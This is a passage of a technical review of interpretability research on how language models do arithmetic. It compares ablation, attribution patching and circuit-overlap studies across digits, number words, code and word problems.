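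Their arithmetic test also can't give the accuracy per calculation needed for the damage curve. The intact Llama got only about 60 percent of the test problems right. If each step of a GSM8K problem were as hard, the model would solve about 13 percent of four-step problems, but it solved 79.3 percent of GSM8K. The test requires two operations in a single pass, whereas a written solution usually requires one at a time.

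*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), by several of the same researchers, used zero ablation on single layers and tested the models on GSM8K and 500 problems from MATH. In most of the models, mathematical ability depended on a few critical layers, which remained the same after further training on how to respond to users or solve problems. This suggests that such training refines existing mechanisms more than it builds new ones.

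#### Limited recovery after retraining

If the remaining layers could easily take over the work of the removed ones, retraining should restore the model's abilities. Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen and eight each from Llama and Mistral. They then retrained all of each model's remaining parameters on solutions that its intact version had written for GSM8K's training problems.

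| GSM8K accuracy | Intact | Layers removed | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

The models were trained on almost 54,000 examples of the kind of problem in the test, so a lack of relevant practice probably doesn't explain the gap. But the result doesn't show which lost ability caused it. Testing the bare sums after the same retraining would help to identify it. If scores recovered on GSM8K but not on the bare sums, the models must have learnt a different way to calculate in written solutions.

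Shrestha and colleagues did measure bare arithmetic in the experiment that used a more general set of retraining examples. Removing a quarter of the layers reduced the average accuracy of the three models to 29 percent, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. Llama returned to about 50 percent, compared with 60 percent when intact.

Much longer training may not be enough either. Minitron is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed, which was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. It still did poorly on the bare arithmetic problems, and after some further retraining it solved 23.9 percent of GSM8K. Shrestha and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because Minitron differs from their models in how many layers were removed, which ones, and how it was trained afterwards. Its developers also reported better results after several further stages of training, so the experiments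 don't show that recovery is impossible.

### Parameters found with easy and hard problems

An older study, *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to testing whether mathematics at different levels depends on the same parts of a model. It introduces a method called MathNeuro and applies it to five models with one to eight billion parameters. MathNeuro scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations that reach it, then selects the weights that score highest on mathematical problems, leaving out any that also score highly on reading comprehension or general knowledge.

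In Llama 3.2 1B, the method selected less than 2 percent of the parameters. Setting these to zero removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems, while performance on the non-mathematical tests fell about as much as after removing random parameters.

Christ and colleagues also tested models without the GSM8K parameters on other mathematics. The models lost nearly all their ability on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, on MathQA, and on another set of grade-school problems. This is direct evidence that competition problems depend on parameters that school problems also need.

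They repeated the search using MATH instead of GSM8K, and removing the parameters it found destroyed performance on MATH. But they don't report how much the two sets of parameters overlap, or how removing the MATH parameters affects GSM8K. The overlap they do report, about 95 percent or more, is between sets found with different random samples of problems from the same dataset. If models solve harder problems with the same mechanisms they use for school problems, plus others, the MATH set should contain most of the GSM8K set.

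The cross-test also doesn't show that the shared parameters calculate. In an example from GSM8K, the ablated model failed to write a coherent solution, so it never reached a calculation that would test whether it could still add. The parameters could instead be necessary for writing mathematical solutions of any kind. Most of the non-mathematical tests were multiple-choice, so they would have missed a general loss of the ability to write step-by-step reasoning. It would have been useful to test the ablated model on bare sums as well.

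Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) did test bare arithmetic in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They used 100 GSM8K problems to look for the attention heads that models with 1 to 14 billion parameters rely on for that benchmark. They removed many different combinations of heads, rather than one head at a time, and estimated each head's effect from the results. Removing the five most important heads greatly reduced accuracy on both GSM8K and bare arithmetic but had relatively little effect on general tasks.

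This shows that some parts found with word problems are also necessary for bare sums. They aren't sufficient, because the models did poorly when the researchers kept only the task-specific heads and removed most of the others. Attention heads move information between tokens, so these five heads may supply the numbers to the parts that calculate.

### Why two tasks can fall together

An ablation can lower accuracy on both bare sums and word problems even if the two don't share an arithmetic primitive, because it can damage the model's ability to read numbers. A model that can no longer retrieve the 80 from "20 + 80 + 160" will fail at that sum both on its own and in a word problem, even if it uses a separate adder for each. To check for this, researchers could ask the ablated model to copy the second number. If it can't, the experiment doesn't test the adder. If it copies the number correctly,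 they could use activation patching to check whether the correct numbers also reach the position where the model adds them.

Damage that isn't specific to arithmetic can still be narrower than the collapse caused by removing keystone neurons. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that removing neurons selective for computer code from three small models lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random sets of the same size. The neurons could support arithmetic, but they could also support something else that programs and written solutions share, such as keeping track of named quantities. A test of news summaries might not detect such damage, so programs without arithmetic would be a better control.

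Backup parts can distort the comparison in either direction. A model may normally use the same adder for bare sums and word problems, but switch to another part for only one of them when the adder is removed. It would then fail at one task and still succeed at the other. Two tasks can also fail together because the ablation removed a backup they share, even if their main mechanisms are separate. Comparing the activations of the remaining parts before and after ablation would show whether any of them had taken on a new function.

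Floor effects arise when accuracy is so low that it can't fall much further. If a model scores zero on both bare sums and competition problems, researchers can't tell whether the damage was equal. In the experiment on OLMo-2, the model kept 68 percent of its accuracy on university-level mathematics, but most questions in that test have ten options, so guessing gets about 10 percent. Accuracy above guessing fell from 13.4 to 5.8 points, so the model kept only about 44 percent of it.

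The choice of test can change which layers seem to matter for mathematics. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on MathQA by at most 6 points, with moderate losses spread across the early and middle layers. Shrestha and colleagues found sharp drops on GSM8K at particular layers in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. MathQA is multiple-choice, whereas GSM8K requires a written solution, so one wrong calculation can do more harm on GSM8K.

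Researchers can avoid the floor effect by removing parts gradually and comparing tasks while the model still solves some of each. The steps must be small because accuracy can stay near its original level and then drop suddenly. In Mishra's study, removing 40 of one model's 336 attention heads halved its accuracy on GSM8K. In the smaller models, removing heads in large steps skipped the range between 25 and 50 percent of the original accuracy, and reaching it required removing heads one by one.

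Researchers should also count how many answers the scoring program can read at each step. When Mishra used a poor measure of importance to choose which heads to remove, only 56 to 64 percent of the answers had a recognisable format. With a better measure and the same number of heads removed, more than 97 percent did. Part of the extra loss of accuracy with the poor measure could therefore have come from answers that the program couldn't read.

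## Comparing circuits across wordings of the same calculation

Circuit comparison measures how many of a model's parts two tasks share, whereas ablation shows which tasks fail together when some parts are removed. The simplest comparison uses one calculation in several wordings, such as 44 + 22 in digits, in English words or in Python. The numbers and the operation stay the same, so a difference between the circuits should come from the wording or from errors in locating the circuits.

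### Locating a circuit

Researchers can test whether a neuron matters for 44 + 22 = 66 by patching its activation from that sum into a run on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as 44 − 22 = 22. If this makes 66 more likely, the neuron helps to produce that answer. But activation patching requires a separate run for every neuron, and Llama-3-8B has about 459,000.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

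attribution = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for 66 over 22 changes with the neuron's activation. If the activation is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and the gradient is 0.05, the estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.05 = 0.1. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and the difference affects the answer. Scoring every neuron takes one ordinary run on each prompt and one backward pass to calculate the gradients. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from 1 to 3. It can be wrong if the effect levels off in between, so the highest-scoring neurons are worth checking with activation patching.

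Researchers can measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of 1,000 neurons each share 500, they contain 1,500 distinct neurons in total, so the index is 500/1,500, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit is shared.

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit works without the rest of the model:

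faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − baseline score) / (score of the full model − baseline score)

The score measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer, and the baseline is the score when the circuit's contribution is also removed. A circuit found with one wording can be tested on another.

A problem's loading on a circuit is the sum of the attribution scores that the circuit's neurons get on that problem. For example, if the circuit for sums in digits had only three neurons, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.05 on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", that problem's loading would be 0.25.

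### Symbols, code and word problems

Naganna and colleagues compared symbolic arithmetic, Python code and word problems in three Llama models. In all three formats, the answer was a single number token. For each operation and format, they used attribution patching to choose 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, ranked these again by activation patching, and kept the top 200.

They then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. The three-way Jaccard index was highest when they kept about 50 to 100 neurons per layer from each format, and fell when they kept more. If the neurons were chosen at random, the index would keep rising as the sets grew. The most important neurons are therefore more widely shared across formats than lower-ranked ones.

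For addition in Llama-3-8B, the shared set whose function was examined has 784 neurons. If it comes from the top 200 neurons in each of the upper 16 layers, about a quarter of the 3,200 neurons chosen for each format are common to all three formats. Three random choices of that size would share less than one neuron on average.

Two experiments tested whether the shared neurons matter. The keep-only experiment replaced the activations of all neurons except the shared ones with averages, from layer 16 upwards. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's with about 100 to 500 neurons kept per layer, while for multiplication and division it improved more gradually. The knockout experiment ablated only the shared neurons. Faithfulness fell quickly, whereas ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

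These results support a shared late stage of calculation, but they concern only part of the process. The researchers located the circuits on prompts that the model had answered correctly, and the keep-only experiment left attention and the earlier layers intact. Those parts could process code and word problems differently and still pass the same numbers to the shared neurons. In the experiment by Mamidanna and colleagues, a simple routing scheme was enough for bare sums but failed when the sum was in a sentence.

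High faithfulness also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Naganna and colleagues divide the correct answer's logit by the highest logit of any token. If those logits are 18 and 20, the score is 0.9, even though the model would output a different token. With a baseline score of 0.4, faithfulness would be (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.83. Their baseline also ablates the attention heads, which the keep-only experiment leaves intact, so some of the faithfulness may come from those heads. The comparison with random neurons, which did worse, is therefore more informative than the faithfulness value alone.

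#### The same neurons with different labels

If the shared neurons have the same function in every format, they should respond to the same patterns in each. Naganna and colleagues assigned each shared neuron to heuristic families, such as result range or result modulo, separately for each format. In Llama-3-8B, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, averaged across the four operations. The figure was 53.9 percent for addition and between 20 and 25 percent for the other operations.

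A neuron can belong to several families, so an inexact match can still be close. If a neuron has the labels "result range" and "result modulo" in symbols and gains "operand pattern" in word problems, the two sets of labels have a Jaccard index of 2/3. The average index for pairs of formats was 0.75. This is higher than the 30.6 percent rate of exact matches, but much of the overlap would occur by chance because some labels are very common. For multiplication, the index was 0.76, and randomly shuffled labels gave 0.57. Exact matches were rarer but further above chance in relative terms, at 20.1 percent for multiplication compared with 2.4 percent after shuffling.

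The labels can understate or overstate consistency. A neuron gets a label if it matches the pattern by at least 0.6, so a drop from 0.61 to 0.59 removes the label. But the families ignore the exact numbers involved, so a neuron that responded to results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 400 to 430 in code would count as consistent. For addition, 190 of the 784 shared neurons got no label. The evidence that the same neurons are important in each format is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do the same thing in each.

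### What repairing a failed answer shows

Models often solve a calculation in one format but not in another. Llama-3.2-1B solved 21.0 percent of multiplications in symbols, 48.2 percent as word problems and 73.3 percent in Python. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4, 65.3 and 96.9 percent, respectively. Either the model uses different circuits in different formats, or it uses the same circuit but sometimes fails to activate it correctly.

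To decide between these explanations, Naganna and colleagues took calculations that a model got right in Python or as a word problem but wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this repaired over 97 percent of failed additions and subtractions in Llama-3-8B. It repaired 80 to 85 percent of failed multiplications. For division, it repaired about 90 percent when the activations came from word problems, but the results with Python varied and got worse with larger sets. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

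Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from different activations of a shared circuit. However, the transfer may have supplied the finished answer. In Llama-3-8B, a probe's accuracy in reading the answer at the last token first exceeds 50 percent at layer 19, and thirteen of the sixteen layers in the transfer are at or after layer 19. Experiments by Stolfo and colleagues also indicated that the late feed-forward blocks in GPT-J mostly carry the result.

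This explanation is more plausible because copying a neuron's activation into another run also copies what the neuron adds to the residual stream, whatever the format. The model then converts the stream into a token in the same way in every format. If the shared neurons produced "95" in the Python run, they can also produce it in the symbolic run, even if that run would normally have used other neurons to calculate it.

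The failure of random neurons doesn't rule this out, because they wouldn't carry the answer. Naganna and colleagues also describe a control that takes the activations from a calculation with different numbers, but they don't discuss its outcome. If those activations failed to produce the correct answer, that would show that the repair depends on the particular calculation and doesn't just switch the model into doing arithmetic. It still wouldn't show whether the activations carry a finished answer or the information needed to compute one, because either would be wrong for the new problem.

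Researchers could distinguish them better with other experiments. They could repair a failed 36 + 59 with activations from 30 + 65, which has the same result. If this works as well as using activations from 36 + 59 itself, the transfer needs only the result. They could also use activations from a prompt that asks the model to copy the number 95 from a text. If those repair the sum, the experiment shows that the formats share a way of writing numbers, which is a much weaker finding than a shared way of adding them. A third option is to transfer only the activations of neurons in layers 16 to 18, before the answer is reliably readable, and let the failed run compute the rest.

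### Digits and number words in 13 models

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 additions and subtractions of two or three numbers. They wrote each problem in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. When a problem was in words, the models had to answer in words too.

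For each format, the researchers compared every problem with a version that had its signs flipped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They measured how strongly the model favored its own answer to the original problem over its answer to the flipped one. They used the model's own answers instead of the correct ones so that the method would find the neurons the model used even when it was wrong. The circuit for a format was the 1 percent of neurons with the highest average attribution scores.

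| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit (Jaccard) | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

The models did better in the formats with more overlap, and the formats had the same order of overlap in every model. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, although the correlation for Italian wasn't statistically significant. With only 13 models, even the English correlation has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.92. These correlations don't show that overlap causes higher accuracy, because a generally better model could have more of both.

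Comparing problems within a single model avoids this last difficulty. Correct answers loaded more strongly on the digit circuit than wrong ones, with a positive and significant correlation in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The median correlations were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29.

The result also held when the researchers used real patching instead of attribution. They ran each model on the sign-flipped problem but gave the digit circuit its activations from the original problem. This restored the model's original preference more on problems it solved than on problems it failed. The relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much stronger than when they patched random neurons from the same layers.

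#### Predicting failure and success

The model almost never solved problems that loaded weakly on the digit circuit, and was more likely to solve those that loaded strongly, though success was still uncertain. De Varda and colleagues therefore say they can predict failure more confidently than success. We would expect this if the circuit is necessary but not sufficient, since the model could use it and still misread a number or write the wrong word.

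Some of the asymmetry comes from how hard the verbal formats were. Median accuracy in Italian was 7 percent, so for a model at that level, always predicting failure would be right 93 percent of the time. Testing whether the asymmetry persists in a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers would be more informative.

The researchers did balance accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, but for a different purpose. They worried that the digit circuit might predict success only because the model solves most sums in digits, so they chose 1,600 correct and 400 incorrect answers in each format. The circuit from each format then predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. The correlations were highest between the verbal formats, which suggests that these formats share something beyond what they share with digits, perhaps the parts that read or write number words.

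A circuit located only on the 400 incorrect answers in digits was a poor predictor, with correlations of −0.05 for English, 0.11 for Spanish and 0.10 for Italian. A circuit located on the 1,600 correct answers gave correlations of 0.30 to 0.38. The smaller sample may explain part of the difference, but the result also suggests that the model uses different neurons when it answers incorrectly, or uses the same ones less consistently.

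In the same model, uncertainty about the next token predicted correctness slightly better than loading did in English, accounting for 11.9 percent of the variation compared with 11.0 percent. It did much better in Spanish, at 20.4 percent compared with 5.3 percent. Loading is useful mainly because it connects an error to particular neurons, which uncertainty can't do.

### How much overlap is a lot

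The overlap of 0.145 between the English and digit circuits is about 29 times what chance would give. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons and each circuit contains 1% of them, or 1,000. A neuron has a 0.01 × 0.01 chance of being in two random circuits, so they would share about 10 neurons, and their expected Jaccard index would be 10/1,990, or about 0.005. But an overlap of 0.145 still corresponds to only about 253 shared neurons, a quarter of each circuit.

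The overlap between tasks that have no arithmetic in common is a better baseline than chance, which is too low. Every task requires the model to pick a next token, and some neurons may matter for that whatever the task. Important neurons also tend to lie in the same layers. If they were all in a quarter of the layers, neurons chosen at random from those layers would already give an index of about 0.02.

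In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Formal reasoning included arithmetic in digits and words, logic and computer code. De Varda and colleagues based their program on this study, so the methods are similar.

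| Two circuits, each with the top 1% of neurons | Jaccard index | Shared neurons out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets | 0.005 | 10 |
| Tasks from different domains | 0.047 | 90 |
| Italian words and digits | 0.069 | 129 |
| Spanish words and digits | 0.078 | 145 |
| Tasks from the same domain | 0.098 | 179 |
| English words and digits | 0.145 | 253 |

By this standard, the overlap for English is about three times the baseline, not 29 times. For Spanish and Italian it is about one and a half times the baseline, which is below the average for two tasks in the same domain. The circuits for the same sum in Italian words and in digits therefore seem to share fewer neurons than the circuits for two different reasoning tasks often do. The comparison is rough, because Han and colleagues studied larger models that had been further trained to follow instructions, and included only tasks that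 the models did well.

Comparing overlap with chance can also mislead because the ratio between them depends on circuit size. For tasks from different domains, the index was 0.030 (about 60 times chance) when Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, and 0.102 (about 4 times chance) when they kept the top 5 percent.

Unrelated tasks can share neurons without depending on them to the same extent. When Han and colleagues replaced the activations of the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one formal task with misleading ones, accuracy fell by an average of 32 percentage points on other formal tasks, but by only 3 on tasks from other domains. Their results extend evidence of shared neurons to models above 32 billion parameters, but the 32-point average combines arithmetic with logic and code, so it doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

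The ideal control would use the same model, the same text and the same kind of answer, but no calculation. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, come close. They asked five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters either to calculate 2 * 1 + 3 or to spell it out as "two times one plus three". They also had the models do the same calculation written in words and answer with a number word. They defined a circuit as a set of connections between parts of the model, not as a set of neurons.

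The circuits for calculating expressions written in digits and in words overlapped relatively strongly, and each worked fairly well on the other format. The circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out were less alike, even though the input was the same. This is evidence that the overlap reflects calculation and not only the text. The control was imperfect, because in Llama-3.1-8B the spelling-out circuit could also support calculation reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that this circuit contained unnecessary connections. In Qwen3-8B, spelling-out circuits with only as many connections as the task needed transferred less well to other tasks.

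They also caution that a low Jaccard index doesn't prove that two mechanisms are separate. The index counts every connection or neuron equally, but a few may account for most of the effect. If the 253 neurons that English and digits share included the most influential ones, the two formats could depend on largely the same mechanism even though the other 747 differ. Faithfulness and loading are better at detecting this because they measure effects, not just membership.

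### Reconciling the two studies

Naganna and colleagues may have measured about as much overlap between circuits as de Varda and colleagues did, although the two papers describe it differently. If the 784 shared neurons for addition come from the top 200 per layer, about a quarter of each circuit is shared in both studies. Naganna and colleagues emphasise how much that quarter can do, and describe arithmetic as largely independent of its format. De Varda and colleagues find that three quarters of the English circuit lies outside the digit circuit, and emphasise how much the shared quarter varies.

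Naganna and colleagues should also find more overlap because their models always answered with a number token, so the same neurons could produce the answer in all three formats. De Varda and colleagues' models had to begin a different word in each language, such as "sixty", "sesenta" or "sessanta". At the last token before the answer, a circuit includes neurons that choose this output as well as any that add. The low overlap for Spanish and Italian could therefore come from producing different words, even if the addition were the same.

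Naganna and colleagues also used only correct answers, whereas most of the verbal answers in the other study were wrong. Averaging over wrong answers may bring in neurons that have little to do with successful addition. Measuring the overlap again with only correct answers would show how much accuracy matters, and asking for the result of "forty-four plus twenty-two" in digits would show how much the answer's format matters.

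The explanations of failure are also compatible. Suppose a model reads "quarantaquattro" in an Italian sum but doesn't connect it with 44. The neurons that add 44 and 22 in digits then don't get the right input. The problem loads weakly on the digit circuit, as de Varda and colleagues observe, and supplying the right activations might correct the failure, as in the experiments by Naganna and colleagues. A weak loading therefore doesn't show that the model used a separate adder for Italian, because the model may not have added the numbers at all.

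Researchers could examine such failures by combining the two methods. They would copy activations from "44 + 22 =" into the failed Italian run, but only in the layers before the answer becomes readable. If the model then began to write "sessantasei", the later layers could complete an Italian sum from what the digit circuit had prepared. If this failed but copying the same layers from a successful Italian run worked, the two formats would probably differ in more than how the model reads the numbers.

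## Testing whether harder tasks reuse the same circuits

When a sum is written in Italian words or Python code, the model still only has to add. A harder task requires something more, such as converting the total into a month, applying two operations in the right order, or working out from a story which numbers to add. Researchers can use such tasks to test whether the same parts of the model still do the adding.

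### Adding months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so the model could compute 6 + 8 = 14 and subtract 12 to get February. It could also move six steps around a circle of twelve months. The second method is plausible because the model represents months as points on a circle at the position where the month appears in the question.

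To find out which it does, the researchers looked for small sets of directions in the residual stream that they could swap between two questions with a predictable effect. For example, swapping the directions for the starting month between "six months after October" and "two months after April" should turn the second question into "two months after October" and change its answer from June to December. At the last token, they could swap the starting month and the number of months separately until the feed-forward block of layer 18. After that block, they could swap only the answer. Questions about weekdays and hours gave the same result, and so did plain additions, though less cleanly. The circle of months didn't reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it to combine the inputs.

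Swapping results between tasks showed that the model adds ordinary numbers before it subtracts 12 to find the month. When the researchers copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, it tended to write 14 or 114. Over 60 percent of swaps from month questions into sums gave the predicted total or that total plus 100, and none made the model write a month. Totals of 9 and 21 both stand for September, but they led to different numbers, so the model had not yet subtracted 12.

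Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on bare sums to read the helix account's circles, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They then used these probes to change the total in the other tasks, which comes close to training a probe on easy problems and testing it on harder ones. On average, the answers moved to the intended month or hour. But the researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger than the model's own, and the method largely failed for some questions, such as "three months after January".

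#### Removing 28 neurons

These swaps copy a finished total, so alone they show only that the tasks share a format for totals. The ablations test whether the same neurons produce those totals. The researchers selected neurons in layer 18 whose output points strongly along the directions that carry the sum. They chose the threshold by eye, and it selected 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons for bare addition. The same threshold selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

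| Accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B | Intact | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the layer set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months, 1 to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The ablation tables don't include random sets of 28 neurons, but removing more than 14,000 others did far less damage, which largely addresses the concern that removing any 28 neurons would be just as harmful. The tables also don't include a task without addition, such as copying a month from the question.

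The model kept 25 percent of its above-chance accuracy on bare additions, 34 percent on weekdays, 39 percent on months and 52 percent on hours. If every task depended equally on these neurons, the shares should be similar. However, the bare additions went up to 100 + 100, while most of the other sums were much smaller. Other layers may be able to handle some small sums, or the model may have memorized some answers, such as the month after January.

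Less direct wording weakened the effect further. When the question asked in which month someone's birthday would fall, the intact model got 50.8 percent right, and removing the 28 neurons lowered this to 34.1 percent, about two thirds of the original. For a question about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39.5 to 23.0 percent. Removing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it slightly more, to 20.3 percent. Perhaps the model answered only the easiest cases correctly in these wordings, and those cases depend least on the 28 neurons. Comparing the same pairs of month and offset across wordings would test this.

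#### What the shared neurons do

Each of the 28 neurons responds to the total with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and neurons with the same period work together. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons with period 5 together indicate a remainder of 2, which is correct for a total of 22. When the researchers removed only the two neurons that distinguish odd from even totals, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

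The activations also suggest how a model could combine two numbers on a circle, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in this model multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. A formula such as cos x cos y − sin x sin y requires multiplying the two, though Feucht and colleagues only hypothesize that this split helps. In bare additions, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings, so the two tasks use the same neurons but supply their inputs somewhat differently.

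This is the clearest case so far of a model reusing specific neurons in a new task, and it shows that a model can reuse them and still answer wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B answered all the month questions correctly when the total was at most 12, but only 55 percent when it was higher. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (a total of 30), swapping its result into a bare sum still gave the correct total in 63 percent of cases. The addition had often worked, and the error came in converting the total to a month. The study covers only addition in one model, and its questions are much easier than competition mathematics.

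### Using one task's circuit for another

Kisako and colleagues went a step further and included word problems from GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. To compare tasks, they measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how well a circuit found on one task works on another:

cross-task faithfulness = (score with only the other task's circuit − score on an altered problem) / (full model's score − score on the altered problem)

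Suppose the problem is 2 * 12 + 3 and the altered problem is 13 − 4 + 9. Their answers are 27 and 18, so the score is the logit of 27 minus the logit of 18. It might be 6 when the full model runs on the first problem and −4 when it runs on the second. The researchers then run the model on the first problem again, but replace the signals on every connection outside the circuit with those from the altered problem. If the score is now 2, faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.6. The other task is used only to choose which connections to keep.

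The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, followed by those for Qwen3-8B. Each circuit contains the top 2.5 percent of the model's connections.

| Circuit found on | Three-number sums in digits | The same sums in words | Operator order | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.80 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.77 |
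| Word problems | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.92 / 0.99 |
| Operator order | 0.29 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.14 |
| Spelling out a sum | 0.41 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.69 / 0.78 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.03 / 0.23 |

On arithmetic problems written in digits, including subtraction and multiplication, the word-problem circuit does as well as the circuit found on those problems. It doesn't help with every task, since it scored only 0.28 in Llama and 0.00 in Qwen on subject–verb agreement.

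The circuit for spelling out a sum scored about as well on word problems as the circuits for sums did, although spelling out takes no calculation. The scores therefore don't establish that word problems and bare sums share an adder. The word-problem circuit also worked well on spelling out, scoring 0.88 and 0.77. Kisako and colleagues describe this circuit as intermediate between calculation and converting expressions. These tasks could mostly share the parts that read numbers and pass them on.

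The models were also bad at the word problems, which they had to answer without writing any steps. Llama-3.1-8B solved 11.4 percent and Qwen3-8B solved 36.8 percent. The faithfulness score can still be high, because it measures only whether the model prefers the answer to one version of a problem over the answer to another. In most cases, the word-problem circuit therefore explains a preference between two numbers rather than how the model solves the problem. Even a score of 0.66 can mean little, since a circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" scored that on word problems in Qwen3-1.7B.

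The results also call for caution because the researchers located every circuit using only the first token of the answer, which is the first digit in models that split numbers into digits. They later scored complete answers for four of the tasks in Qwen3-8B, and the pattern for sums written in words changed little, but they did not include word problems. In addition, the circuit for bare sums reproduces only about 0.6 of the full model's behaviour on those sums, so if it fails on a harder task, it may be missing parts that bare sums need too.

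### Does the model settle the order first?

To calculate 6 + 2 * 5, a person decides to multiply first, multiplies 2 by 5, and then adds 6. If a model did the same, its circuit for calculating would include its circuit for choosing the first operation. Kisako and colleagues tested this by asking models for the first term to calculate in expressions such as 6 + 2 * 5 and 6 * 2 + 5. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answered almost perfectly.

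The resulting circuit was of little use for calculation, scoring 0.29 and 0.24 on sums in digits, hardly better than the circuit for subject–verb agreement. The researchers suggest that the models may not use a fixed circuit for operator order when they calculate, and might instead compute several terms at once, using memorised answers or a bag of heuristics.

This is only weak evidence against a decomposition into steps. A circuit that only chooses the first operation has no parts for adding or multiplying, so it should do badly on calculation even if the model always determines the order first. The better test is whether the calculation circuit can also choose the order, since a circuit for the whole task should contain the circuit for each step. The calculation circuit scored 0.43 of a possible 0.51 in Llama and 0.36 of 0.57 in Qwen, but this gives little support for a decomposition because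 the subject–verb circuit scored 0.40 and 0.31 on the same task.

The first-token measure probably made operator order too easy for unrelated circuits, because a circuit only had to favour 2 over 6 to answer "2 * 5". Most of the linguistic circuits did worse when the researchers scored the whole answer. Comparing the calculating circuit's whole-answer score with those lower scores would be more informative. A simpler explanation for the separation is that naming the first operation on request may be a different skill from applying it, just as people can follow a grammatical rule that they can't state.

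### Additions of different lengths

Circuits can differ even when the task stays the same and only the length of the numbers changes. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ranked the model's roughly 79,000 connections by their estimated importance. Two combinations count as similar if their rankings are strongly correlated, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

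With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations form a single family. At 0.6 they split into about five: both numbers equally long, lengths that differ by one digit, the first number longer, the second number longer, and a second number with only one digit. Whether the model uses "the same circuit" for all additions therefore depends on the threshold. Sun takes the single family at 0.4 as a sign of common components for arithmetic, but judging whether 0.4 is high would require including a task with no arithmetic in the comparison.

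Gemma-2-2B's accuracy declined smoothly within a family as the numbers grew, but could drop sharply between families. The model was generally better at addition when the first number was longer than the second, and swapping the two could change its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun concludes that the model doesn't fully apply the rule that a + b equals b + a.
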